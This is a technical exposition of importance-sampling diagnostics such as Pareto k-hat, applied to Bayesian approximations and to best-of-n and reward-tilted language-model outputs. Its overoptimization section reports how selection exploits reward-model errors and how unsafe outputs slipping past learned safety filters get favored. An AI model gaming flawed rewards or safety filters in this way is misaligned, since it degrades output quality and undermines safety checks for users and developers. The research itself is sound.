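At a correlation of 0.99, the search ends at a KL divergence of about 2 nats, but exp(KL) in the order that matters for sampling is above 10²⁰. The tail shape k equals the correlation ρ. When a Gaussian proposal is narrower than a Gaussian target with the same center, k is 1 minus the ratio of the proposal's variance to the target's. Along the diagonal, the proposal has variance 1 − ρ² and the target 1 + ρ, so the ratio is 1 − ρ.

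### Why the largest weights follow one family of curves

For exponential waiting times, the weights follow a power law exactly. Most weights don't, but their largest values tend toward a common form. Two theorems from the 1970s, by Pickands and by Balkema and de Haan, show that for most textbook distributions the values above a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Among weights above u, the share that exceeds u by more than y is

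(1 + k × y/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ sets the scale and k the shape. A power law shows why the cut-off hardly matters. If the chance of exceeding M is c × M^(−1/k), then among weights above u, the share above 2u is 2^(−1/k), whatever c and u are. When k is zero the curve becomes an exponential decline, and when k is negative the weights have a maximum, at u − σ/k.

As with the waiting times, a weight w raised to the power a has a finite average only if a is below 1/k. That average is the integral over M of a × M^(a − 1) times the chance that w exceeds M, and with a power-law tail the integrand scales as M^(a − 1 − 1/k). The variance is therefore finite only if k is below 1/2, and the average only if k is below 1. Since weights always average 1, the true k can't exceed 1, though an estimate of it can.

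Yao and colleagues express the same fact through the Rényi divergence, a family of distances indexed by an order α:

log(sum of p(x)^α × q(x)^(1 − α)) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + chi-square), and as the order approaches 1 the divergence approaches KL(target || proposal). The true k is 1 divided by the order at which the divergence becomes infinite, so it doesn't measure how large the divergence is at lower orders. For example, a filter that keeps one output in a million has a KL of 13.8 nats, but its weights are bounded, so the divergence is finite at every order.

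### Smoothing the largest weights

K-hat is a by-product of Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which Vehtari and colleagues designed to stabilize estimates that depend on a few large weights. For n draws, the method works as follows.

1. Sort the weights and set aside the M largest, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, rounded down. That is 20 weights out of 100, or 300 out of 10,000.
2. Use the next largest weight as the cut-off u, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the M weights above it. The fitted shape, after a small adjustment, is k-hat. The adjustment pulls it toward 0.5 with the force of ten extra tail weights, so with M = 20 a fitted value of 0.8 becomes 0.7.
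3. Replace the M largest weights with the values that a typical sample of M from the fitted distribution would contain, keeping their order. The z-th smallest becomes u + (σ/k) × [(1 − (z − 1/2)/M)^(−k) − 1].
4. If any new value is above the largest original weight, lower it to that weight.

The smoothed weights then go into the self-normalized estimate. Suppose M is 20 and the tail is a pure power law with k = 0.7. In 80% of samples, the largest raw weight is between 5 and 39 times the cut-off. If the fit is right, smoothing sets this weight to 13 times the cut-off, or leaves it unchanged if it is already lower.

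Smoothing adds some bias to the estimate but removes much of its variance. Vehtari and colleagues prove that, for an idealized version with the tail parameters fixed in advance, the variance of the smoothed estimate tends to zero even if the raw weights have infinite variance, provided that f² has a finite average under the target. Ionides's older method caps every weight at √n times the average weight. This also makes the variance finite, but the cap is often too low. In high dimensions it is sometimes too high, because one enormous weight raises the average and therefore the cap.

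### The thresholds and their reasons

Below a k-hat of 0.5, the variance appears finite and the error shrinks at about the normal 1/√n rate. Vehtari and colleagues consider it too strict to reject everything above 0.5, since smoothed estimates remain useful somewhat beyond that value.

Their argument for a higher limit starts from the error, which for k between 0.5 and 1 shrinks roughly as n^(k − 1). Requiring an error of about 10% gives a minimum number of draws:

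n = 10^(1/(1 − k))

| k | Minimum number of draws | Increase in draws that halves the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 320 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 1,000 times |

The waiting times with a = 0.2 fit this formula, since their k is 0.8 and their error is roughly 10% at 100,000 draws.

Solving the formula for k gives the largest k-hat that a sample of a given size can support, 1 − 1/log₁₀ n. This is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 100,000. An earlier version of the method warned at 0.7 whatever the sample size. The published version warns when k-hat exceeds

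min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7)

so small samples face a stricter test, and 0.7 applies from about 2,000 draws upward.

The limit stays at 0.7, even though the formula would allow 0.8 for 100,000 draws, because the main source of error changes at about that point. Up to about 0.7, most of the error in a smoothed estimate is random, and the analyst can estimate it from the weights. Above that, bias from the smoothing dominates at every sample size, and the usual standard error doesn't include it. The estimate may still be good, but the analyst can no longer tell how good. A k-hat above 1 means that the weights look like a sample from a distribution with no finite mean.

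Vehtari and colleagues call the 10 in the formula ad hoc and intend the formula only as an order-of-magnitude guide. The estimate of k is also noisy. With 300 tail weights, a k-hat of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 could easily be noise.

### Simulations and a test on tumor data

Exponential waiting times make a good first test because the true k is known. In the published simulations, the target has rate 1 and the proposals have higher rates, from 1.3 to 10, so the proposal produces long waits too seldom. The variance of the weights becomes infinite when the proposal's rate reaches 2. (One passage of the earlier version gives the proposal a rate of 1/3. That must be a slip for a mean of 1/3, because a proposal with rate 1/3 would have longer waits than the target and its weights could never exceed 3.)

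With 100,000 draws, the average k-hat values for the six proposals were 0.23, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.90. These match the true values, 1 − 1/rate, to two decimals. Over 1,000 repetitions, smoothing always had a lower typical error than plain importance sampling. Ionides's method did slightly better than smoothing only for the proposal with rate 2, at intermediate sample sizes.

When f is unbounded, the k-hat of the weights alone can be too low to reflect the error in estimating the mean of f. For the proposal with rate 3, k-hat was 0.67 for the weights, 0.79 for the weights times the wait and 0.93 for the weights times the squared wait. An analyst estimating the average wait should therefore fit the tail of f × w. If f takes both signs, Vehtari and colleagues fit both tails and use the larger k-hat.

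They also tried the method on leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model by predicting each observation from all the others. Refitting the model for every omitted observation is slow. Importance sampling avoids the refitting by using the full-data posterior as the proposal and the posterior without one observation as the target. Their data covered 105 proteins measured in 283 breast tumors. Exact refitting would have taken 125 days, whereas importance sampling took less than a minute once the 105 full-data models were fitted.

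K-hat exceeded 0.7 in 352 of about 30,000 cases under a Gaussian model, and in 53 under a model that tolerates outliers. MCMC reruns showed that the estimated standard errors were accurate where k-hat was below 0.7 but not above it. Refitting only the flagged cases took 42 hours. The diagnostic was useful because it located a small number of failures, and a high value usually indicated an observation with unusual influence on the model.

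### Large k-hats from weights without heavy tails

The exponential example is an unusually easy case for k-hat because the whole weight distribution is Pareto. In another simulation, the target was a standard normal and the proposal was a normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The variance rule gives a true k of 0.36, whatever the proposal's mean, but k-hat was 0.66 with both 100 and 100,000 draws. A third simulation used a pair of Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal, and its weights were bounded. Its k-hat fell from 0.64 with 100 draws to −0.28 with 100,000, when the draws had produced weights close to the bound.

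K-hat describes the part of the tail that the sample has reached, which may be very different from the tail's limiting behavior. Vehtari and colleagues regard this as a strength. They tested a normal target in up to 1,024 dimensions with a Student's t proposal that had the same variance and heavier tails. The weights are always bounded, so the true k is negative and the variance is finite. But in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and 10,000 draws never come near it. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight, and k-hat eventually rose above 1.

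The Gaussian log weights from the coin-toss section behave similarly. Every power of such a weight has a finite average, so the true k is zero. The log weight is −s²/2 + s × z, where s is its standard deviation and z is a standard normal variable. In a power law, the log weight rises by k each time the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of e. For a Gaussian, the chance falls by that factor when z rises by about 1/z, which adds about s/z to the log weight. The tail therefore looks like a power law with a shape of very roughly s/z, where z is the number of standard deviations that the largest draws have reached.

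That number grows very slowly. The weights that enter the fit start at 1.9 standard deviations with 10,000 draws and at 2.7 with a million. Matching the generalized Pareto curve to the quantiles of those weights gives approximate values for k-hat:

| Standard deviation of log weight | KL (nats) | 1 + chi-square | k-hat, 10,000 draws | k-hat, 1 million draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
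| 2 | 2 | 55 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 485 million | 1.5 | 1.2 |

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, k-hat would fall to 0.7 only after about 10¹⁹ draws. A large k-hat is therefore not evidence that the variance is infinite.

K-hat is still a good guide to accuracy. With 10,000 draws, it reaches 0.7 at a KL of about 2.4 nats, where the variance formula gives a standard error of 11%. With a million draws and a KL of 4.5 nats, k-hat is about 0.8, just under the limit of 0.83 for that sample size, and the standard error is 9%. Both errors are near the 10% that Vehtari and colleagues aimed for, although their derivation assumed a power law. In the second case, the fixed limit of 0.7 would flag an estimate that is fairly accurate.

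For Gaussian log weights, then, a k-hat above 0.7 from samples of ordinary size means the distributions are at least two or three nats apart. This conversion doesn't hold for other weights. The correlated pair from the start of this section has k = 0.7 at only 0.62 nats. A hundred independent pairs with correlation 0.5 have a KL of 19 nats, but their true k is 0.5, the same as for one pair. Their k-hat is higher than one pair's only because the sample is finite.

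The 1,024-dimensional example shows how little it can help to give the proposal heavier tails than the target, as textbooks recommend. *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022) lists assessing approximations and estimating divergences among the uses of k-hat. *Challenges and Opportunities in High Dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka et al., 2021) applied it to both. The paper compared normal and Student's t approximations with two kinds of normalizing flow, which bend a simple distribution into a more complicated shape. In higher dimensions, objectives meant to make the approximation cover the whole posterior were hard to optimize and didn't improve accuracy. More flexible families could improve accuracy but were harder to fit.

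Like k-hat, the largest weight's share of the total, used in the example of Knuth's lattice paths, depends on which regions the sample has reached. For power-law weights, both diagnostics imply the same order of magnitude for the required sample size. But the share depends on a single draw and varies a lot between samples even when n is large, whereas k-hat uses hundreds of weights. Both meet Chatterjee and Diaconis's requirement that a diagnostic not be an importance sampling estimate itself.

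Both also fail on Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, where almost every sample contains only equal weights and so shows no tail. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge the example but say they have not seen this behavior in practice, except in very small samples.

### Testing variational approximations

Yao and colleagues started with a linear regression with 100 predictors and 10,000 simulated observations. Variational inference stops when its objective changes by less than some tolerance. K-hat was 4.4 with the software's default tolerance of 1% and 0.61 with a tolerance of 0.001%. The family of approximations was therefore adequate, and k-hat was high at the default setting because the search stopped too early.

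In a logistic regression experiment, an approximation with independent coordinates became worse as the correlation between predictors rose from 0 to 0.99, as it had in the two-parameter example, and k-hat generally rose too. Accuracy on held-out data improved because the prediction problem became easier, so an analyst who watched only the predictions would have concluded that the fit was getting better. The gap between the predictive scores of the approximation and the true posterior grew sharply at a k-hat of around 0.7.

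The hardest case was a cancer classifier with 7,129 genetic features and 72 patients. Variational inference took minutes instead of the hours MCMC needed, but its k-hat was 9.8. The true posterior of some coefficients had two peaks, and the approximation found only one of them.

A high k-hat indicates that the approximation as a whole is poor, but some of its estimates may still be accurate. Yao and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which simulates many data sets from the model, fits an approximation to each and checks whether its medians are too high or too low on average. In a model of treatment effects in eight schools, k-hat was 1.00, but the estimate of the first school's effect was unbiased on average. Computing k-hat for each parameter separately can't replace this test, because in the same model the k-hats for individual school effects were misleadingly small. The approximation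 was too wide for each effect, and a proposal that is too wide produces no large weights.

A low k-hat can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with two narrow peaks, one at 0 with 80% of the probability and one at 3 with 20%. A Gaussian approximation will settle on one of them. If it settles on the larger, every draw has a weight of about 0.8 and k-hat is low, even though KL(target || proposal) is about 22 nats if each peak has a standard deviation of 0.2. Yao and colleagues suggest that estimating this divergence from the smoothed weights could reveal the missing peak, but the estimate would use the same draws, none of which come from that peak. Their other suggestion, starting the search from several scattered points, has a better chance of finding it.

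### One model written in two ways

*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) also uses the eight-schools model. Large Language Bayes (Domke, 2025) is a method that uses a language model to write many candidate statistical models for a problem described in plain words. It then averages their answers, weighting each candidate in proportion to its evidence, the probability it assigns to the observed data.

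The evidence is the unknown constant in the weights. The method estimates its logarithm by averaging K unnormalized weights and taking the log of the average. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average, and the shortfall shrinks as K grows.

The eight-schools model has two standard forms. The centered form draws each school's effect directly from a normal distribution with a shared mean and spread. The non-centered form draws a standard normal number for each school, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. Both describe the same model, and Xu checked numerically that their densities agree to within rounding error. They therefore have the same evidence but different approximations. In the centered form, the schools' effects are close together when the spread is small and far apart when it is large, which creates a funnel shape that no Gaussian can match.

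Using Gaussians with independent coordinates, Xu found that the non-centered form scored 1.81 nats higher than the centered form with K = 1, which would give the same model 6.1 times as much influence. With K = 2,000, the ratio was still 2.2. The non-centered estimate was then within 0.015 nats of the true log evidence, while the centered estimate was 0.8 nats too low, which corresponds to 45% of the true evidence. The centered form's effective sample size was at most about 0.01% of the draws, compared with 3% to 7% for the non-centered form.

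Xu computed k-hat from 200,000 draws for each form of several models. A positive gap below means that the non-centered form scored higher.

| Model | Gap at K = 1 (nats) | k-hat, centered | k-hat, non-centered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight schools | 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Simulated data, 64 groups | 3.46 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| Three-level hierarchy | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | −0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
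| Counts | −0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

In every configuration, the form with the lower score had the larger k-hat, including those where the centered form did better. The minimum sample sizes also fit the eight-schools results. A k-hat of 0.64 requires about 600 draws, and the non-centered estimate had almost converged by 500. A k-hat of 0.90 requires 10 billion, far more than the 2,000 that Xu tried.

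A higher k-hat did not always mean a larger gap. The three-level model had a higher k-hat than eight schools in both forms but a smaller gap. An analyst could use k-hat to decide which evidence estimates to distrust, but not to correct them.

Domke's method reduced the problem by using a better proposal, a Gaussian with the posterior's own means and covariances. With K = 20, it lowered the ratio for eight schools to 1.9, but the ratio for 64 groups was still 8.9. Such errors can change conclusions. With the simpler approximation and K = 2,000, eight of nine simpler rival models scored above the centered eight-schools model even though the data supported them less.

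A candidate's form depends largely on the language model that writes it. Xu collected 360 programs from six language models. GPT-4o mini used the centered form in all 47 programs that Xu could classify, and Claude Opus 5 used it in none of 57. Xu did not run these programs through the full method, so the counts measure how often the conditions for an error arise, not how often the final answer is wrong. The proposed repair automatically generates the other form, checks that it matches the original, and keeps the higher score. For the centered eight-schools program, this cut the shortfall from 0.8 to 0.015 nats.

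## Picking or training language model outputs by reward

A developer who selects outputs by a known rule can work out the weights in advance, whereas a statistician checking an approximate posterior has to discover how far it lies from its target. The simplest rule is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n outputs from the base model for a prompt, scores them with a reward model (usually a language model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) and keeps the highest-scoring one. That output is a draw from the target. Here n is the number of candidates in each pick, not the number of samples used in an estimate.

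### The weights of best-of-n

Let U be an output's reward rank, the share of base outputs that score lower, and suppose that no two outputs tie. Among base outputs, U is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns a particular output if one of the n draws is that output and the other n − 1 all rank below it. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and the others all rank below it with probability U^(n − 1), so

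w = n × U^(n − 1)

With n = 100, the median output has a weight of about 10⁻²⁸, an output at the 99th percentile has a weight of 37, and the best output has a weight of almost 100. Only the top 4.5% of outputs have weights above 1.

The chance that best-of-n returns an output ranked below u is u^n. It follows that −log U has an exponential distribution with average 1/n under the target, which gives the average log weight:

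KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Under the base model, the average of U^(2n − 2) is 1/(2n − 1), so

1 + chi-square = n²/(2n − 1)

For n = 100, KL is 3.61 nats, exp(KL) is about 37 and 1 + chi-square is about 50, so a sample of 1,000 base outputs has an ESS of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) tabulates these formulas and several others, including n − 1 − log n for KL(base || best-of-n). This is 94 nats at n = 100, because best-of-100 almost never returns the mediocre outputs that the base model usually writes.

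The KL rule works unusually well for best-of-n. Under the target, the log weight has a standard deviation of (n − 1)/n, which is below 1 nat for every n. For large n, exp(KL) is about 0.37n and 1 + chi-square is about 0.5n, so the two ways of choosing a sample size give similar results. Text length makes no difference, because the KL of best-of-n never exceeds log n.

Researchers who measure best-of-n usually rely on these weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) both generate a large pool of outputs and average the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n. Each output's weight then depends only on its rank and is close to n × U^(n − 1). The 2026 paper uses 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts, which gives an ESS of about 160 per prompt at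 n = 100. At n = 8,192, only one subset exists and the ESS per prompt is 1, so the precision comes entirely from averaging over prompts.

K-hat behaves differently because it falls as the number of base outputs grows. The weights cannot exceed n, and close to that limit they are spread almost evenly, which corresponds to a true k of −1. For n = 100, fitting the generalized Pareto curve to the expected tail gives a k-hat of around 3 with 1,000 base outputs, around zero with 10,000 and about −0.6 with 100,000. K-hat falls because the sample has become large enough, with a standard error of 7% at 10,000 outputs, while the target stays 3.61 nats away. In general, k-hat falls to around zero at roughly n² base outputs.

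### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Real outputs are discrete, and the same short answer can turn up several times among n draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is then only an upper bound. Suppose that the base model gives an output of equal or lower reward with probability F, and one of strictly lower reward with probability G. Best-of-n returns the output with probability F^n − G^n, and its weight is

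(F^n − G^n) / (F − G)

This is the average of n × u^(n − 1) over ranks u between G and F. Averaging evens out the weights, which can only lower the KL because w log w is convex in w.

The simplest example from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one nearly every time. KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. The three-outcome model from the first section is an intermediate case. If the reward ranks C above B and B above A, best-of-100 returns C 63% of the time, and its KL is 3.14 nats, while the formula gives 3.61. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true KL has almost reached its maximum of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

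The gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For n = 100, the bound guarantees a small gap only if that probability is far below 1 in 20,000. A page of text easily meets this condition, but a short factual answer does not. When Beirami and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was much too high even at n of about 20. They propose a correction that needs only ε, the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned. With c = 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the chance that this output appears at least once among n draws, the estimate is

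(1 − c) × [log n + (n − 1) × log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + c × log(c/ε)

averaged over returned outputs. In the three-outcome model this gives 3.16 nats, very close to the true 3.14. They conjecture, from tens of thousands of numerical trials, that the average is never too low.

The simple formula overestimates how far away the optimized model is, so a developer who uses it to plan an estimate will err on the safe side by planning for more samples than needed.

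### Tilting the base model by reward

Developers also train models on reward directly, usually with a KL penalty. The training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(optimized || base)

where a smaller β allows more drift. The ideal solution multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z, the base model's average of exp(reward/β), so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential tilting. To see why it is the best solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β × log Z − β × KL(optimized || tilted). The first term doesn't depend on the optimized model, and the second is largest when the optimized model equals the tilted one. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

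If rewards are Gaussian under the base model, the log weight, reward/β − log Z, is Gaussian too, and the formulas from the coin-toss section apply. At a KL of 3.61 nats, 1 + chi-square is then exp(7.23), or about 1,400, compared with 50 for best-of-100 at the same KL. A third rule, keeping only outputs above a reward threshold, gives every kept output the same weight and has the lowest possible chi-square for that KL.

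| Selection rule at 3.61 nats | Average reward, in standard deviations above the base model | Largest weight | 1 + chi-square | Base outputs for a 10% standard error in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the top 1 in 37 | 2.3 | 37 | 37 | 3,600 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 50 | 4,900 |
| Exponential tilting | 2.7 | no limit | 1,400 | 138,000 |

Tilting gets the most reward for its KL. Mroueh proves that if the reward's tails under the base model are no heavier than Gaussian, no method can raise the average reward by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. When rewards are Gaussian, tilting reaches this limit by producing more outputs with extremely high rewards, which are the outputs a base sample is most likely to lack. About 9.5% of the tilted model's outputs score more than 4 standard deviations above the base average, compared with 0.3% for best-of-100 and 0.003%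 for the base model.

Equal KL therefore does not mean equal ESS, although a small sample may not show the difference. With unlimited data, the ESS is 2% of the sample for best-of-100 and 0.07% for the tilted model. But with a typical sample of 1,000 base outputs, the ESS is around 20 for best-of-100 and 15 for the tilted model, because the sample contains none of the outputs with the largest weights. With 100,000 outputs, the ESS is roughly 2,000 for best-of-100 and 300 for the tilted model. K-hat shows the difference with fewer outputs. With 10,000, it is about zero for best-of-100 and about 0.9 for the tilted model.

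The gap widens when there are more samples to choose from. Best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10 nats and a 1 + chi-square of 30,000, compared with 485 million for Gaussian log weights at the same KL.

Chatterjee and Diaconis have a theorem for exactly this kind of tilting. They state it for Gibbs measures, the distributions of statistical physics in which a state's probability depends on the exponential of minus its energy divided by the temperature. Minus the reward plays the part of the energy, and β that of the temperature. Write b for 1/β and F(b) for the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(b × reward). The slope F′(b) is then the average reward of the tilted model, and the second derivative F″(b) is the variance of its reward. The KL and the standard deviation s of the log weight under the target are

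KL = b × F′(b) − F(b)

s = b × √F″(b)

The theorem covers estimates of the normalizing constant Z from base samples. It requires that exp(b′ × |reward|) have a finite average for some b′ above b. With exp(KL + r × s) samples, for any r > 0, the average relative error is at most

exp(−r × s/4) + 4/r

With exp(KL − r × s) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most

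exp(−r × s/2) + 4/((1 − δ) × r²)

Both bounds follow from the general theorem in the coin-toss section and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a log weight is far from its average.

In Chatterjee and Diaconis's physical examples, the energy is a sum over many particles, so the threshold becomes sharp on a logarithmic scale, as it does for coin tosses. The threshold may not be sharp when a whole text gets a single score. For the tilted model in the table, s is 2.7 nats and KL is 3.6 nats. The theorem guarantees an average error below one half only with around 100 billion base outputs, although the variance formula gives a 10% standard error with 138,000.

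### Reward errors grow with n

When no two outputs have the same reward, the KL, ESS and k-hat of best-of-n depend only on n and the sample size. They would be the same if the reward model scored outputs at random, so they measure drift but don't show whether selection makes the outputs better or worse. A developer needs some measure of true quality for that.

Gao and colleagues studied this relation early on. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. Optimizing against a small model first raised the large model's score and then lowered it, a pattern they call overoptimization. With d for the square root of KL, the large model's score under best-of-n followed the curve

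d × (a − c × d)

where a and c depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2c). They chose it from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed a different curve, d × (a − c × log d), and used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare different methods, partly because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

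Independent Gaussian noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline by itself. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward, so true reward keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues infer that the noise has some other distribution or that another kind of failure is involved.

Rare but large errors in the reward model can make best-of-n return bad outputs. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is perfect except on 1 in 10,000 outputs from the base model, which are worthless but get the top score. The reward model's root mean square error on base outputs is only 0.01, but best-of-n returns a worthless output 1% of the time at n = 100, 10% at n = 1,000 and 56% at n = 8,192. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a similar problem with learned safety filters.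 Some unsafe outputs pass the filter by mistake, and selecting for reward can then favor them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theory. Let ε be the reward model's root mean square error on base outputs. Its average error on optimized outputs is the base model's average of weight × error, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

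ε × √(1 + chi-square)

For best-of-n, the limit is about ε × √(n/2). In the example with n = 8,192, the limit is 0.64 and the actual loss can reach 0.56, so the inequality can be nearly tight.

They measure success against a comparator, any distribution of outputs with high true reward that the developer would like to match. Let C be the comparator's 1 + chi-square relative to the base model. (They call C a coverage coefficient, but it is an average weight, not the share of the target above a given weight.) For any selection method and any allowed C of at least 16, they construct a problem in which the method falls short of the comparator by at least

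(1/4) × ε × √C

More computation can't remove this shortfall, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information. With ε = 0.05 and C = 50, the shortfall is about 0.09.

For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε)/n + ε × √n

once n is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls with n, because more candidates are likelier to include a good one. The second rises with n, because the winner comes from further out in the tail, where the reward model's errors have more influence. The best compromise is an n of roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). A matching lower bound shows that best-of-n cannot do better in general. Making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate therefore reduces the guaranteed shortfall only about 100 times, whereas the limit for all methods falls 1,000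 times. Best-of-n does reach the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator's largest weight is not much greater than its average weight C.

Aouad and colleagues ask how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards are Gaussian, the data consist of m comparisons between pairs of outputs, and a share p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

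√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pm))) standard deviations

The second limit assumes that the developer knows nothing about outputs outside the m comparisons, which involve at most 2m outputs. On average, at most 2pm of these suit the prompt, and the best of 2pm Gaussian draws is about √(2 × log(2pm)) standard deviations above average. The result suggests letting the KL divergence grow with log m, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. The assumption is a strong one, because reward models are meant to generalize to outputs they haven't seen.

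They tested the dependence on m using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest trained reward model under best-of-n, a straight line in √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for a line in log m and 57% for a line in m. For that model, the data therefore confirm slow growth but not the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models, and exponential tilting gave similar results to best-of-n.

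### Penalizing chi-square instead of KL

Since chi-square controls how much selection magnifies reward errors, Huang and colleagues penalize it directly. Their method maximizes average reward − β × chi-square/2, and the solution gives each output the weight

w = max(0, (reward − λ)/β)

where λ makes the weights average 1. The weight rises in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially. To use it, the developer draws a pool of base outputs, finds λ from their rewards, and then applies the accept-or-reject method from the waiting-times section.

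The number of draws needed depends on the largest weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that weight is around ten, whereas exponential tilting with the same β can produce weights up to about 22,000. A larger pool makes the sampling more accurate without pushing the selection further into the tail, so the guarantee doesn't get worse with more compute. With the right β, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve.

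The two approaches were compared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 outputs per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models tested, and ARMO is the largest.

| Base model | Best-of-8,192, OASST | Chi-square penalty, OASST | Best-of-8,192, ARMO | Chi-square penalty, ARMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
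| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Best-of-8,192 made every base model worse with the weak reward model, and the penalty prevented this. With the strong reward model, best-of-8,192 did better in all four cases, by a wide margin for Mistral. The formula gives the same KL of about 8 nats for all the best-of-n columns, so the developer could not have predicted from the drift alone which result to expect.

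The comparison also favors the penalty because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed, very large n. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as the penalty. They attribute this to the task, in which an answer is either right or wrong. The ideal comparator therefore keeps only correct answers and weights them equally, which makes best-of-n close to optimal.

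*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* disputes the choice of objective. Because reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, the paper measures success by win rate, the chance that an output beats one from the base model. It measures reward error by how often the reward model misjudges such a pair. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-square penalty can be arbitrarily worse. Performance still suffers if n is too large. To prevent this, the paper proposes drawing a large pool of outputs and picking one at random from the top 1/M by reward, which is the threshold rule in the earlier table. This keeps the weights at about M or below, however large the pool.

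## Reinforcement learning on outputs of an older model copy

Training on reward changes the model at every step, unlike best-of-n, which leaves the base model unchanged and so keeps the importance weights for a given n the same. The model generates a batch of outputs, a reward function scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In principle, each update needs outputs from the current model, but in large-scale training they usually come from a slightly older copy.

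Training on outputs of an older model copy saves time. For models that use tools such as web search, generating the outputs often takes more than 70% of training time, according to *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Some outputs also take far longer than others. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) mentions coding tasks where some attempts finish in minutes and others last hours or days. If the optimizer waits for the slowest attempt, expensive processors sit idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by having one group of processors generate text continuously while another updates the model and periodically sends over new parameters.

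Engineers call the older copy that generates the outputs the "sampler" and the current model the "trainer". The sampler is the proposal and the trainer is the target, so an output's weight is its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler.

### Different probabilities from identical parameters

The sampler and the trainer can produce different results even when their parameters are identical, because they run on different software. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

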